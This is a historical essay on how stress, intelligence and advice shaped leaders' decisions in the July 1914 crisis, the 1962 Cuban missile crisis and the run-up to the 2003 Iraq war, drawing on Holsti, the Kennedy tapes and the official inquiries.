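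On 28 June 1914 a Bosnian Serb nationalist in Sarajevo shot dead Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the throne of Austria-Hungary, and his wife. On 5 and 6 July Germany promised to back Austria-Hungary in whatever it did to Serbia. On 23 July Austria-Hungary gave Serbia 48 hours to accept a list of demands. Serbia accepted most of them, but Austria-Hungary declared war on 28 July. Russia, which supported Serbia, mobilised part of its army on 29 July and ordered the rest to mobilise on 30 July. Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August and on France on 3 August. It invaded Belgium on 4 August, and Britain entered the war that night.

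### Holsti's count of the documents

In *The 1914 Case* (1965), the political scientist Ole Holsti tested how the crisis had affected leaders' judgment. Coders read the leaders' messages in five published collections of documents, from Austria-Hungary, Britain, France, Germany and Russia. They recorded where the writer treated time as a factor in a decision, and where he described his own side, an ally or an enemy as having a choice or having none. Agreement between coders was 0.87, where 1 would be perfect.

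Holsti divided the weeks from 27 June to 4 August into twelve periods containing roughly equal amounts of text. Leaders wrote much more toward the end, so the later periods are much shorter. He then ranked the periods by how often leaders mentioned time pressure and compared the early periods (up to 28 July) with the late ones (from 29 July on). His statistic, U, counts the pairs in which a late period ranks below an early one. If there were seven early periods and five late ones, and all five late ones ranked highest, U would be 0. The chance of that in a random ordering would be 1 in 792.

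Alexander George's *The Impact of Crisis-Induced Stress on Decision Making* (1986) quotes Holsti's later summary of the findings. As stress rose, communication increased enormously, and leaders often ignored or rejected information that did not fit their expectations or wishes. They wrote more about time pressure and concentrated on the immediate consequences of their actions. They also saw fewer and fewer choices for themselves and their allies, but thought their enemies were relatively free to choose. Kaiser Wilhelm II of Germany, for example, told the Tsar that responsibility for the coming disaster "will not be laid at my door", and that the Tsar could still prevent it.

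Leaders also had reasons to write such things without believing them. A ruler who persuades a rival that he himself has no choice left may get the rival to back down, and he will look better to historians who read the file. Holsti replied that the most private documents, such as the Kaiser's marginal notes on telegrams, showed much the same pattern as the rest.

More seriously, Holsti's test cannot separate the effects of stress from changes in the situation. Once armies start to mobilise, even a calm minister will write more about time. The documentary record is also incomplete. Keiger's *Thinking the Causes of World War I* describes how governments fought over blame for the war by selecting and cutting the papers they published. Some of the most important exchanges are missing. The surviving messages between Belgrade and St Petersburg, then Russia's capital, have large gaps from mid-June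 to mid-July but none after 25 July. Holsti's figures are therefore more reliable for the last week than for the weeks in which Vienna and Berlin made their plans.

### What stress does to judgment

George describes the relationship between stress and performance as an upside-down U. Moderate stress makes people more alert and improves their work, but beyond some point, which differs between people and tasks, their performance gets worse. They notice less, consider fewer options, and tend to fall back on whatever worked last time. They are less willing to accept information that contradicts their beliefs. They give less thought to side effects and the longer term, so they may settle a question early just to be rid of it.

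*An Analysis of Crisis Decision-Making* (Vanderelst, 1969) cites a visual search experiment in which people who had to make five times as many decisions in the same period made fifteen times as many errors, so their error rate per decision tripled. But as George points out, most such experiments used students and fairly simple tasks. Foreign ministers have more experience than students, and a staff to help them.

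Studies of real crises give mixed results. *Integrative Complexity of Communications in International Crises* scored leaders' messages for how many distinctions they drew and how flexibly they used information. Scores were lower in two crises that ended in war (1914 and 1950) than in three that ended peacefully (1911, 1948 and 1962). As the crises reached their climax, scores fell in 1914 and rose in 1962. This might not mean that simple thinking caused the wars, because a leader who has already decided to fight has less reason to write a subtle telegram.

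*Asymmetrical Perceptions of Power in Crises* (Winter, 2003) found that British and German newspapers and diplomatic documents in 1914 increasingly exaggerated the other side's desire for power and played down their own side's. This would have made each government feel more threatened, even when the messages it received were accurate. More reports might not have helped if officials distorted them in the same direction.

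However, George cites detailed case studies in which decision-making stayed acceptable or even improved during a crisis. The researchers had no direct measure of stress, so they could not easily tell whether those leaders were under moderate or extreme stress. The evidence supports the idea that too much stress damages judgment, but it does not show that every leader in a dangerous crisis is under that much stress.

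### The decisions of early July

Holsti acknowledged a rival view from the sociologist Theodore Abel, who had argued in 1941 that leaders weigh their chances carefully and decide on war long before the fighting starts, never in a burst of emotion. If that happened in 1914, the crucial decisions should have come before the flood of messages.

On 5 July Count Hoyos, an Austrian diplomat, was in Berlin to ask for German support. The German foreign secretary was away on his honeymoon, so Hoyos saw his deputy, Arthur Zimmermann. According to World News Research's *The Blank Check*, Hoyos later recalled Zimmermann putting the likelihood of a European war at 90% if Austria acted against Serbia, and promising support anyway. The figure comes from one man's memory and may be too neat. That afternoon the Kaiser discussed the matter with a handful of military men, including the war minister. The chancellor,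 Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, confirmed the promise the next day. Germany's leaders had no deadline and a manageable number of telegrams, so they had time for a much fuller discussion, but they didn't hold one.

Ministers met in Vienna on 7 July. All except István Tisza, the Hungarian prime minister, wanted demands so harsh that Serbia would have to refuse them. Tisza feared a war with Russia, but he agreed within a week. The government then held back its ultimatum until the French president had left St Petersburg, so that the French and Russian leaders could not easily agree on a reply in person.

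The leaders also knew that a wider war might go badly. Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, Austria's chief of staff, thought the odds had been good in 1908–09 and still favourable in 1912–13, but in 1914 he called war "a sheer gamble". Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who had built up the German navy, later wrote that his government had been convinced from the start that it would not win. Tirpitz had reason to blame the civilians after the defeat, but Holsti cites an earlier study that also found that German leaders knew they could not successfully fight on two fronts.

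Jarausch (1969), in *The Illusion of Limited War*, describes Bethmann Hollweg's policy as a calculated risk. In 1918 the former chancellor spoke of "a policy of utmost risk" that Germany's isolation had forced on him. Germany and Austria hoped that Russia would stand aside, and many in Berlin thought that if Russia was going to fight, it was better to fight now, before its army grew stronger. A leader who thinks that way has a low decision threshold and may go ahead even if his advisers tell him that a local war will probably spread.

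Historians disagree about how much of the blame belongs to Berlin. *July 1914 revisited and revised* (Williamson, Levy and Vasquez, 2014) traces the decline of the "German paradigm", the view that Germany was chiefly responsible. But shifting blame from Berlin to Vienna does little to support the overload explanation, since Vienna also chose a confrontation weeks before the messages piled up. The usual definition of a crisis, which Vanderelst takes from the political scientist Charles Hermann, is a threat that comes as a surprise and leaves little time to respond. This describes St Petersburg's position after 23 July quite well, but not that of Vienna, where ministers had been creating the surprise and setting the deadline.

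### The last week

Overload and haste do more to explain why nobody stopped the war once it was close. On 25 July Tsar Nicholas II approved a list of forces that might have to mobilise against Austria, and added the Baltic fleet by hand. The fleet could threaten only Germany, but none of his ministers pointed this out. The Kaiser saw the Russian ships in the Baltic as a real danger and refused Bethmann Hollweg's request to leave the German fleet in Norwegian waters.

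The Kaiser read Serbia's reply to the ultimatum only on 28 July, nearly three days after Serbia delivered it. He thought "every reason for war drops away" and wanted Austria to occupy Belgrade and negotiate. Austria declared war that day, and Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg did not send the proposal to Vienna until the evening. Faster communication might have helped, though Bethmann Hollweg also weakened the proposal when he passed it on.

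The Russian orders fit the stress account less well than they first seem to. An opinion piece in The Peninsula recounts that the Kaiser's telegrams persuaded the Tsar on 29 July to limit himself to partial mobilisation. The next day his generals and his foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, persuaded him to order full mobilisation. The generals had no plan for mobilising against Austria alone, and feared that improvising one would leave them unready if Germany attacked. Sazonov then told the chief of staff to give his orders, smash the telephone and disappear for the rest of the day, so that the Tsar could not change his mind again.

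On 29 July the German ambassador told Sazonov that further Russian mobilisation would force Germany to mobilise too, and that a European war could then hardly be avoided. Sazonov thought war was coming anyway and was more afraid of mobilising too late. A review in Berfrois of Sean McMeekin's history of Russia's part in the war repeats the common argument that a settlement might still have been possible if the Russian government had realised what mobilising first would mean, but Sazonov already had that information.

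### Did good Russian intelligence hasten the war?

Russia had excellent sources on Austria. Its codebreakers were reading Austrian diplomatic messages. They apparently also read an Italian telegram, according to a 1993 article in *Mitteilungen des Österreichischen Staatsarchivs*, the journal of the Austrian state archives. The Germans had told the Italians what Vienna was planning, and the Italian foreign minister had cabled the news to his embassies. The evidence that Russia decrypted this telegram is circumstantial. On 18 July Sazonov questioned the Austrian ambassador about Vienna's intentions, and the ambassador apparently convinced him that nothing unusual was coming.

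The article also argues that Russia almost certainly passed the news on to Serbia, whose prime minister that same day told his embassies that he would accept no infringement of Serbian sovereignty. If so, the intelligence made Serbia firmer before the ultimatum arrived, but it did not lead Russia to warn Vienna off in time.

Paul Robinson, a historian of Russia at the University of Ottawa, makes a stronger argument, based on spies rather than codebreaking. In *Better Intelligence, Worse Policy*, written for CIPS, a research centre at his university, he writes that Russia had learned from inside the Austrian General Staff that any Austrian mobilisation would include a secret one in Galicia, the Austrian province on Russia's border. Russia's own mobilisation depended on railways near that border, so if Austria mobilised first, its troops could cross over and wreck the whole process. Russia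 therefore had to answer any Austrian mobilisation with its own, which under the alliance system meant war with Germany. Robinson argues that the information was accurate but did not reveal that Austria did not intend to invade Russia. He concludes that the world would have been much better off if Russian intelligence had been a little worse.

An article in *Zbornik Janković* (2019) partly supports this. It describes an informant known as Agent No. 25, who sent the Russians at least five timely messages in November and December 1912, when Austria and Russia were close to war over the Balkans. In July 1914, the Russians took into account what they had learned about Austrian mobilisation during that crisis. But the 1912 crisis ended peacefully, although Russia was getting very good intelligence at the time.

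The dates also fit Robinson's account poorly. He says Russia reacted to Austria's declaration of war on Serbia, but Russia began military preparations about three days before it. *Mitteilungen des Österreichischen Staatsarchivs* gives a different motive, which is that Russia hoped early measures would frighten Austria out of a war, as they seemed to have done in 1912. The secret about Galicia was a reason to mobilise against Austria, but full mobilisation, which brought in Germany, happened more because the generals had not prepared a plan for a smaller one.

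Robinson is probably right that the intelligence made Russian generals more anxious to move quickly, but less intelligence would not necessarily have been safer. Austrian intelligence was slow to see how far Russia's preparations had gone, so Conrad sent his forces toward the Balkans too early, away from the frontier that worried the Russians most. If the Russians had known this and believed it, they would have had less reason to hurry, so more information about what Austria was doing at that moment might have been the better remedy.

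### When better advice could have mattered

By 1 August it was almost too late for advice. The Kaiser, hoping that Britain and France might stay out, asked to send the army only against Russia. General Helmuth von Moltke, his chief of staff, told him it was "utterly impossible" to advance except according to plan, and the plan began with an attack in the west. Someone would have had to insist on a second plan before the crisis, when the General Staff had years to write one.

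Two or three days earlier, advice could still change minds in Berlin. On 29 July Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, warned that if Britain decided to intervene, it would have to do so at once. The Kaiser was furious, but on 30 July Bethmann Hollweg urged Vienna to accept mediation. Moltke undercut him by telegraphing Conrad to mobilise against Russia immediately. By then Austria was at war with Serbia and reluctant to stop, so even consistent advice from Berlin might have failed.

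The same warning would have done far more good before Germany gave its promise on 5 and 6 July. According to *Beginning the Great War* (Levy, Mulligan and colleagues, 2014), a clear British warning in December 1912 led Berlin to withdraw support it had promised to Vienna. A similar message in early July 1914, or at the latest before the ultimatum of 23 July, is the most likely way better information could have prevented the war. But because the British cabinet had not decided, no adviser could have told the Kaiser that Britain would certainly fight, only that this was likely. The German ambassador in London, Prince Lichnowsky, repeatedly warned Berlin in July not to count on British neutrality, but his superiors thought he was too fond of the English.

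## The Cuban missile crisis: what advice did and did not do

On 16 October 1962 President Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was secretly building nuclear missile bases in Cuba. Two days later Dean Rusk, his secretary of state, reminded him how the governments of August 1914 had got into a war that, as Rusk saw it, none of them really wanted. Kennedy chose a naval blockade over bombing or invasion, and on 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles. Writers on decision-making probably cite this case more than any other as an example of good advice leading to a safer choice.

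Kennedy secretly recorded many of the meetings. *The Presidential Recordings*, edited by Naftali and Zelikow (2001), contains transcripts that show what the advisers said before anyone knew how the crisis would end. Holsti had no comparable record for his study of 1914.

### The September estimate

In the summer of 1962 Soviet ships were unloading large amounts of weaponry in Cuba, whose leader, Fidel Castro, had turned to Moscow for protection. In *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962), a CIA estimate completed on 19 September, American analysts concluded that the Soviets mainly wanted to deter an American attack on Castro. They saw that medium-range missiles in Cuba would give the Soviet Union a considerable military advantage, but thought that basing them there would be "incompatible with Soviet practice to date" and would require Moscow to accept far more risk than it had so far. Missile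 equipment had reached western Cuba a day or two before the estimate was completed.

The analysts were right that missiles might provoke the United States to use force. But they wrongly assumed that Khrushchev saw this danger as clearly as they did, much as French and German officers later assumed that Putin had made the same calculations about Ukraine as they had.

On 4 and 13 September, Kennedy publicly warned Moscow against putting offensive weapons in Cuba, as *The New York Review of Books* recounts. But in *CIA Handling of the Soviet Build-up in Cuba*, the agency's review of its own performance, Lehman (1962) reasoned that the Soviets must have decided by that spring to build up Cuba as a base. The warnings therefore came too late to affect the decision, and committed Kennedy to act if missiles appeared.

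John McCone, the director of the CIA, had suspected since August that the Soviets were putting nuclear missiles in Cuba. He argued that they were well behind in long-range missiles and were installing anti-aircraft missiles in Cuba to keep American spy planes from seeing something important. According to *The “Photo Gap” that Delayed Discovery of Missiles* (Holland, 2005), McCone was partly right for the wrong reason. Khrushchev was relying on camouflage to hide the nuclear missiles, and the anti-aircraft missiles were there to protect them from air attack.

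McCone was a hard-line Republican in a Democratic administration, and he had also suggested faking an attack on the American naval base at Guantánamo as a pretext for overthrowing Castro. He then left for his honeymoon in France and cabled his suspicions from there. Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's estimates board, later said McCone would have lost the argument even if he had stayed, because Kennedy's four leading experts on the Soviet Union would have opposed him. One of them was Llewellyn Thompson, whose advice Kennedy valued in October. McCone's success does not prove he was the better judge, since someone who usually suspects the worst of Moscow will sometimes be right.

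### Five weeks without good photographs

American U-2 spy planes found anti-aircraft missiles in Cuba on 29 August 1962. Similar missiles had shot down a U-2 over the Soviet Union in 1960, and on 9 September Taiwan lost a U-2 over China. The next day McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, asked the officials who planned the flights whether any of them might want to provoke an incident. Holland traces this suspicion to the Bay of Pigs, the CIA's failed invasion of Cuba in April 1961.

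Rusk persuaded the group to replace a long flight over the island with four short ones. Two stayed over international waters, and two crossed small parts of central and eastern Cuba. None covered the west, where the missiles were going, and bad weather stretched the schedule into October.

CIA officers matched a Cuban agent's report of secret work near San Cristóbal, west of Havana, with two refugees' descriptions of large missiles heading that way. They asked the Defense Intelligence Agency to request a reconnaissance flight, because they feared the White House would distrust a request from the CIA. Officials approved the flight on 9 October, although an air force colonel presented an estimate that there was a one-in-six chance of losing the plane. On 14 October the plane took 928 photographs in six minutes. Analysts found the missiles in them the next day, and Bundy told Kennedy on the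 morning of 16 October. War on the Rocks' *Discovering Soviet Missiles in Cuba* points out that the United States had by then failed to detect the operation for nearly six months.

Holland argues that if the missiles had been discovered a week or ten days later, some would already have been ready to fire and Kennedy might have had to settle on worse terms. That is plausible, but readiness affected the debate less than this suggests. Kennedy went on discussing a blockade after the CIA's *Joint Evaluation of Soviet Missile Threat in Cuba* (1962), written in the first days of the crisis, warned that the missiles at two sites "must be considered operational now".

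### From an air strike to a blockade

Kennedy first met the advisers later known as the ExComm (Executive Committee of the National Security Council) shortly before noon on 16 October. Rusk offered a choice between a sudden air strike and a warning to allies and Khrushchev. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, said that a strike must also hit aircraft and airfields and might kill two or three thousand Cubans. The vice president, Lyndon Johnson, wanted to destroy the missiles. Toward the end of the meeting, Kennedy listed the possible attacks, beginning with one on the missiles alone, and said, "We're certainly going to do number one". In the transcript published by the JFK Library, he appears likely to bomb Cuba within days.

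Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, later presented himself as an early opponent of bombing. In his memoir *Thirteen Days* (Kennedy, 1969), he recalled passing the president a note in which he compared himself to Tojo, Japan's leader at the time of Pearl Harbor. A historian of the tapes, writing for the History News Network, considers the memoir unreliable, and the recordings show that Robert Kennedy was less consistent than he claimed. On 16 October he warned that bombing would kill many people, but he also reminded the group that it could invade. Two days later he objected that a blockade would be "a very slow death".

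At the evening meeting on 16 October, which Naftali and Zelikow also transcribed, McNamara suggested a blockade as a middle course. Bundy asked how much the missiles changed the military balance. McNamara said the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought "substantially", but he himself thought not at all. Kennedy also doubted that it mattered much where a missile came from. "Last month I should have said that we don't care," he said. But he had promised to act, and he expected the risks to grow if he did nothing. Better intelligence about the missiles could not have settled whether he should act.

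New photographs on 18 October changed the debate. They showed permanent launch sites, apparently for missiles with twice the range of those already found, and crates that probably held bombers. McNamara now rejected a small strike because there were too many targets and probably more to come. He told Kennedy that the only military action worth considering was a full invasion. General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had also become more open to an invasion. But by the end of the meeting, McNamara was leaning toward a blockade. As with the gloomy estimates of Vietnam, the same facts could support either a much bigger attack or a much more limited response.

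Two arguments strengthened the case for a blockade. George Ball of the State Department compared an attack without warning to Pearl Harbor, and Robert Kennedy said Ball had "a hell of a good point". McNamara pointed out that an air strike would kill at least several hundred Soviet citizens, so Khrushchev would have to respond strongly. At the first meeting, McNamara had mentioned only Cuban deaths, and he needed only more time to think, not new intelligence, to realize that Soviets near the missiles would die too.

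Around midnight Kennedy dictated a note for his own records that "opinions had obviously switched" to a blockade. He had also heard from Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state who wanted to bomb the missile sites, and from Bundy, who now wanted to do nothing because he feared the Soviets would retaliate against West Berlin. At that morning's meeting Kennedy had asked which action would make a nuclear exchange least likely. His fear of escalation probably made him more receptive to a blockade, but it had not stopped him from favouring an air strike on the first day.

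### Thompson and the palm trees

Thompson, who had recently returned from serving as ambassador in Moscow, recommended a blockade on 18 October. He expected the Soviets to respect a blockade against offensive weapons, partly because they cared about having a legal basis for their actions. He wanted to make it easy for Khrushchev to back down, and to send him a message that he would have to show his colleagues, who might restrain him. McCone thought Khrushchev would send his ships straight through, but the ships carrying weapons turned back, as Thompson had expected.

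He was wrong about why the missiles were in plain view. He reasoned that because missiles were so easy to hide in the woods, the Soviets must have wanted the Americans to find them so that negotiations could begin. General Curtis LeMay, the head of the air force, also believed the missiles were easy to hide, but he argued that a blockade would give the Soviets time to move them under the trees. Naftali and Zelikow note that even the mobile missiles were much too large to hide there, which American officials understood only several days later.

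Khrushchev had made a similar mistake. According to Soviet records described in Radchenko and Zubok's *Blundering on the brink*, Marshal Sergei Biryuzov, who knew little about missiles, visited Cuba and reported that palm trees would hide them. In July, Igor Statsenko, the missile division's commander, flew over the sites and saw that the trees stood 40 to 50 feet apart. He and other officers told their superiors, but the news apparently never reached Khrushchev. Soviet planners also neglected the climate. The Wilson Center's *Blundering on the Brink* describes complaints about corrosion, failed fuses and generator blackouts, which Moscow did not act on until August.

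Better advice probably had its best chance of preventing the crisis at this point. Khrushchev's plan depended on secrecy, and he would have learned from an honest report on the trees that secrecy was unlikely. He might have cancelled the operation, or announced the missiles openly, as the Cubans wanted. He might have gone ahead anyway, since he was angry about American power in Europe and afraid that Kennedy would invade Cuba. That fear was reasonable, because the CIA was running a secret campaign to overthrow Castro under Operation Mongoose, and Robert Kennedy was still pressing for more sabotage on 16 October.

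### The Joint Chiefs on 19 October

The Joint Chiefs told Kennedy to attack without warning. LeMay called the blockade "almost as bad as the appeasement at Munich" and predicted that it would lead straight to war. He expected no Soviet reprisal for an air strike if Kennedy made clear that he would fight for Berlin. Kennedy answered that the Soviets would have to respond if the United States killed many Russians, and that if they seized Berlin, his only response would be nuclear weapons.

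General David Shoup, who commanded the Marines, pointed out that the Soviet Union already had far more missiles aimed at the United States from its own territory, and the Americans had not attacked it. He asked how they could then explain attacking Cuba. Kennedy agreed that the danger had existed before the missiles arrived there. Shoup was not arguing for restraint, however. He thought that eliminating the threat would require a large force.

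According to the History News Network, Kennedy met the Chiefs to tell them his decision, not to consult them. The recording Naftali and Zelikow transcribed is less clear, because he also asked when the air force could be ready and how well a strike would work. But he opened by explaining why an attack was dangerous, and nothing the Chiefs said changed his mind. His own caution kept him from ordering an attack that morning. LeMay's prediction about the blockade was wrong, and his prediction about an air strike was never tested.

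### The secret trade over Turkey

On 22 October Kennedy publicly revealed the missiles and announced the blockade, which he called a quarantine. On 26 October Khrushchev privately offered to remove the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. The next day he publicly demanded that the Americans also remove their missiles from Turkey.

Kennedy had been thinking about such a trade for over a week. On 18 October he had said that the 15 American missiles in Turkey were the only sensible thing to offer Khrushchev as a way out. *October 27, 1962 ExComm Transcripts* (Bundy and Blight, 1987) shows most of his advisers resisting, because a trade would look like abandoning an ally under threat. Kennedy kept answering that most people would think it fair, and that he could hardly go to war to keep obsolete missiles. Thompson argued that Khrushchev might still accept the first offer,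 because he could then say he had saved Cuba. Kennedy was doubtful but agreed to try.

That evening Robert Kennedy met the Soviet ambassador. He repeated the public promise not to invade and added privately that the United States would remove its missiles from Turkey within months if Moscow kept this secret. Only a handful of the advisers knew about the private assurance. After the Soviets shot down a U-2 and killed its pilot, the president had also refused that day to bomb an anti-aircraft site, although the group had earlier agreed to retaliate for such an attack. Thompson's advice shaped the public offer, but the president went further than nearly all of his advisers wanted.

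Khrushchev accepted on 28 October. He seems to have decided to retreat before he heard about the private promise, so it may have mattered less than Kennedy expected. The Cold War International History Project (2024) has published notes from the Soviet leaders' meetings and Khrushchev's explanation to the Czechoslovak leader on 30 October. Haas (2023), in *Revisiting the Cuban Missile Crisis*, quotes him as wanting "to save those who might die if the conflict continues."

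Kennedy's government hid the trade so well that it remained an unconfirmed rumour for nearly three decades. Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, had urged Kennedy on the first day to look for a peaceful solution. Foreign Policy's *How JFK Sacrificed Adlai Stevenson* (2022) describes how Kennedy sacrificed him to protect the official story, and the press soon portrayed him as an appeaser. Johnson did not know about the trade, so when he became president and had to decide about Vietnam, he had good reason to think that firmness alone had made Khrushchev back down.

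### What an invasion would have met

On 16 October Taylor described a plan to invade Cuba with a quarter of a million American troops. The landings could have begun about a week after the first air strikes. The planners knew much less about the forces there than they thought.

| Subject | What the Americans believed | What was there |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet troops in Cuba | About 10,000 | About 42,000 |
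| Short-range nuclear weapons | They had seen a launcher but no warheads | Nearly 100 warheads |
| Warheads for the medium-range missiles | Probably stored near the port of Mariel | Stored near Bejucal |
| Four Soviet submarines near Cuba | Armed with ordinary torpedoes | Each also carried a nuclear torpedo |

Smithsonian Magazine's *The Photographs That Prevented World War III* explains that the Soviets could have used the short-range weapons to destroy an invading force. Kennedy repeatedly asked where the warheads were, and the CIA never gave him a definite answer. A CIA official had told him on the first evening that Bejucal was the best candidate, but analysts later settled on Mariel.

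Haas reports that Radchenko and Zubok doubt that Soviet commanders in Cuba had authority to use the short-range weapons against an invasion. That is somewhat reassuring, but officers under attack might not have waited for permission. The crew that shot down the U-2 acted against standing orders, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Another Book on the Cuban Missile Crisis*.

McNamara told Kennedy on 18 October that every plan for attacking Cuba assumed the enemy had no usable nuclear weapons. If there was any chance that it did, he said, the plans would have to change substantially. Accurate intelligence would therefore have given Kennedy another strong reason not to invade. He chose the blockade without it, but if the blockade had failed, the ExComm might well have sent troops into a nuclear battle it did not expect.

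### The same advisers at the Bay of Pigs

In April 1961 about 1,400 Cuban exiles, trained and armed by the CIA, landed at the Bay of Pigs to overthrow Castro. His forces beat them within three days. Kennedy had approved the plan after discussing it with Rusk, McNamara, Bundy and others who would advise him again in October 1962.

The CIA officers who told Kennedy that the landing could succeed had planned it themselves, and they kept the plan from the agency's own estimators. The Joint Chiefs gave the plan a "fair chance". The officer who wrote those words later said he had meant about 30%, but Kennedy seems to have taken them as encouragement. A number might have made him more cautious, as it did some of the officials in Friedman and colleagues' experiments.

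In October 1962 Kennedy heard from advisers who disagreed, including experts on the Soviet Union, and had them work out competing plans in detail. The psychologist Irving Janis used the missile crisis and the Bay of Pigs to argue that better procedures lead to better decisions. David Welch later disputed how a study by Herek, Janis and Huth had scored the missile crisis.

The comparison is attractive because it involves many of the same people, but other things had changed. A failed landing in 1961 threatened Kennedy with embarrassment, while a mistake in 1962 could have killed tens of millions of people. He had also learned from the failure in 1961 to distrust confident officers. This helped him resist the Joint Chiefs, but the same distrust had led his aides to restrict the U-2 flights in September. He had not concluded that invading Cuba was wrong. On 16 October he said that the missiles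 showed the Bay of Pigs had been right, "If we had done it right."

### Process, caution and luck

The best evidence that good process helped is Kennedy's change of mind between 16 and 18 October. He began by planning an air strike, and two days of argument persuaded him and most of the group that a blockade was better. He could take that time because the Soviets did not know he had found the missiles. If he had been forced to respond on the first afternoon, he would probably have bombed Cuba.

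Process explains less about 27 October, when Kennedy secretly offered the trade that most of the ExComm opposed. Here his caution mattered more than the advice. The two are hard to separate completely, since a leader also chooses who advises him and how, as Tyler Jost and his co-authors argue in a chapter summarised in the China and the World Program's *The Role of Advisors* (2025). But Khrushchev, who had poor advice and planned the operation badly, also retreated once he saw how close war was. The American Scholar's *Seconds from Midnight*, a review of Serhii Plokhy's history of the crisis, stresses that both leaders feared nuclear war. That fear may have done more to end the crisis than the quality of either man's advisers.

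The peaceful ending is weak evidence that the decision process was good, and the recordings of the deliberations are much better evidence. Suppose a crisis like this one ends peacefully 90% of the time under a good process and 60% under a poor one. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should raise the chance that the process was good only from 50% to 60% after one peaceful ending.

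Recent histories give luck a larger role. Marine Corps University's *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* finds that they tend to treat the crisis as both a lucky draw and a near-catastrophe, and Literary Hub's *What We Still Don't Know About the Cuban Missile Crisis* calls it "history's luckiest nonevent." The submarine B-59 is the clearest example. On 27 October American ships dropped small explosive charges to force it to the surface. Its captain had lost contact with Moscow. By one officer's account, he thought war might have begun and ordered his crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo. Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer on board, helped calm him. Accounts differ, and nobody can say how close the captain came to firing.

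Kennedy had worried about the submarines three days earlier, when McNamara explained the navy's plan to signal them with harmless charges. The Americans had sent Moscow a description of the signals, but the submarine crews apparently never received it. Kennedy let the navy go ahead, though he might well have stopped it if anyone had been able to tell him about the torpedoes.

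## Iraq in 2003: wrong estimates, political pressure and unread warnings

In September 1962 American analysts failed to foresee nuclear missiles in Cuba. In October 2002 their successors made the opposite mistake, reporting that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. President George W. Bush and the British prime minister, Tony Blair, gave those weapons as their main public reason for invading Iraq in March 2003. Search teams found no stockpiles, and the war and occupation killed more than 4,000 Americans and well over 100,000 Iraqis.

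A better intelligence estimate might not have kept Bush from invading Iraq. People usually blame the war on either bad intelligence or the politicians who distorted it, and both explanations assume that a better estimate would have prevented it.

### Tubes, "Curveball" and old assumptions

Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran in the 1980s. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that its nuclear programme was far more advanced than any foreign intelligence service had thought. Iraq's ruler, Saddam Hussein, kept obstructing the inspectors, who left in 1998. At the end of 2000, American intelligence agencies still saw no firm evidence that he was rebuilding the nuclear programme.

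The presidential WMD Commission, led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, traced the change to the spring of 2001, when the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA thought the tubes were for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium for bombs. The Department of Energy, which employs the government's nuclear experts, thought they were more likely for rockets. The tubes had the same dimensions and alloy as rocket tubes that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996.

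The army's weapons specialists told the CIA that the tubes would make poor rockets, but they did not know the dimensions of the Iraqi rocket. A CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. The agency refused in September 2002, saying it had already judged the tubes to be for centrifuges. The October estimate cited the high price, up to $17.50 a tube, as evidence that Iraq badly wanted them, but an American manufacturer quoted $19.27 for a less precise version.

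Nearly everything the agencies believed about mobile germ laboratories came from an Iraqi in Germany code-named "Curveball", who had made it up. German intelligence restricted access to him, and the one American who met him came away sceptical. Jervis (2010), in *Why Intelligence Fails*, describes how the checks on him were circular. Some CIA officers who handled informants' reports expected analysts to check his story against the other evidence, but many analysts did not know this was their job. His story fitted what the analysts already believed, so they thought him reliable, which strengthened their belief. Serious doubts about him emerged before Colin Powell, the secretary of state, presented the case against Iraq to the United Nations in February 2003, but nobody told Powell.

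Only the State Department's intelligence bureau rejected the conclusion that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The Department of Energy rejected the main evidence but accepted the conclusion, partly because of reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa. The best known of these reports was based on forged documents. Jervis learned that a technical failure had kept the Department of Energy from receiving a CIA cable that discredited them.

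Analysts also dismissed the lack of evidence too easily. Suppose an analyst thinks it 80% likely that Iraq has banned weapons, and then three independent searches find nothing. His estimate should fall only to about 74% if he believes Iraq can fool nine searches in ten, but to 33% if he believes it can fool half of them. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how good Iraq is at hiding weapons. The agencies had little recent evidence about that, but they assumed Iraq was very good at it because it had fooled them before 1991. Some then treated Iraq's explanation that the tubes were for rockets as a cover story, and so as further evidence of a nuclear programme.

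Jervis nevertheless thinks the basic inference was reasonable. Saddam had a record of building such weapons and seemed to have no other reason to obstruct the inspectors. The truth would have sounded absurd: Iraqi scientists, for example, could not account for some missing anthrax because they had dumped it near one of Saddam's palaces and were afraid to tell him. In Jervis's view, better analysis would have made the estimate less certain without reversing it. He compares the evidence to a case strong enough to win a civil suit but not a criminal conviction. The WMD Commission also accepted that the suspicion was reasonable, but blamed the agencies for letting it become a presumption and for not telling leaders how little evidence they had. Both views would have led to an estimate of "probably" with its weaknesses clearly stated.

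### How far politics bent the intelligence

The political scientist Joshua Rovner argues in FPRI's *Fixing the Facts or Missing the Mark* (2011) that intelligence on Iraq was politicized. He calls politicization direct when policymakers bully analysts into changing their findings, and indirect when policymakers signal which findings they will reward.

There is little evidence of direct pressure on the weapons estimate. The Senate Intelligence Committee found no sign that political pressure had caused the errors, according to a statement in the Acronym Institute's *Senate Intelligence Committee Report on Pre-War Intelligence on Iraq* (2004). The WMD Commission questioned the analysts closely, and all of them denied changing a judgment for political reasons. But an analyst who had given in to pressure would have had good reason to keep quiet about it. When a Senate investigator told Richard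 Kerr, who led an internal CIA review, that the committee could not find anyone who had felt pushed, Kerr answered, "Maybe they are wiser than to come talk to you." The White House also refused to show the committee the president's daily intelligence briefs, according to the committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004).

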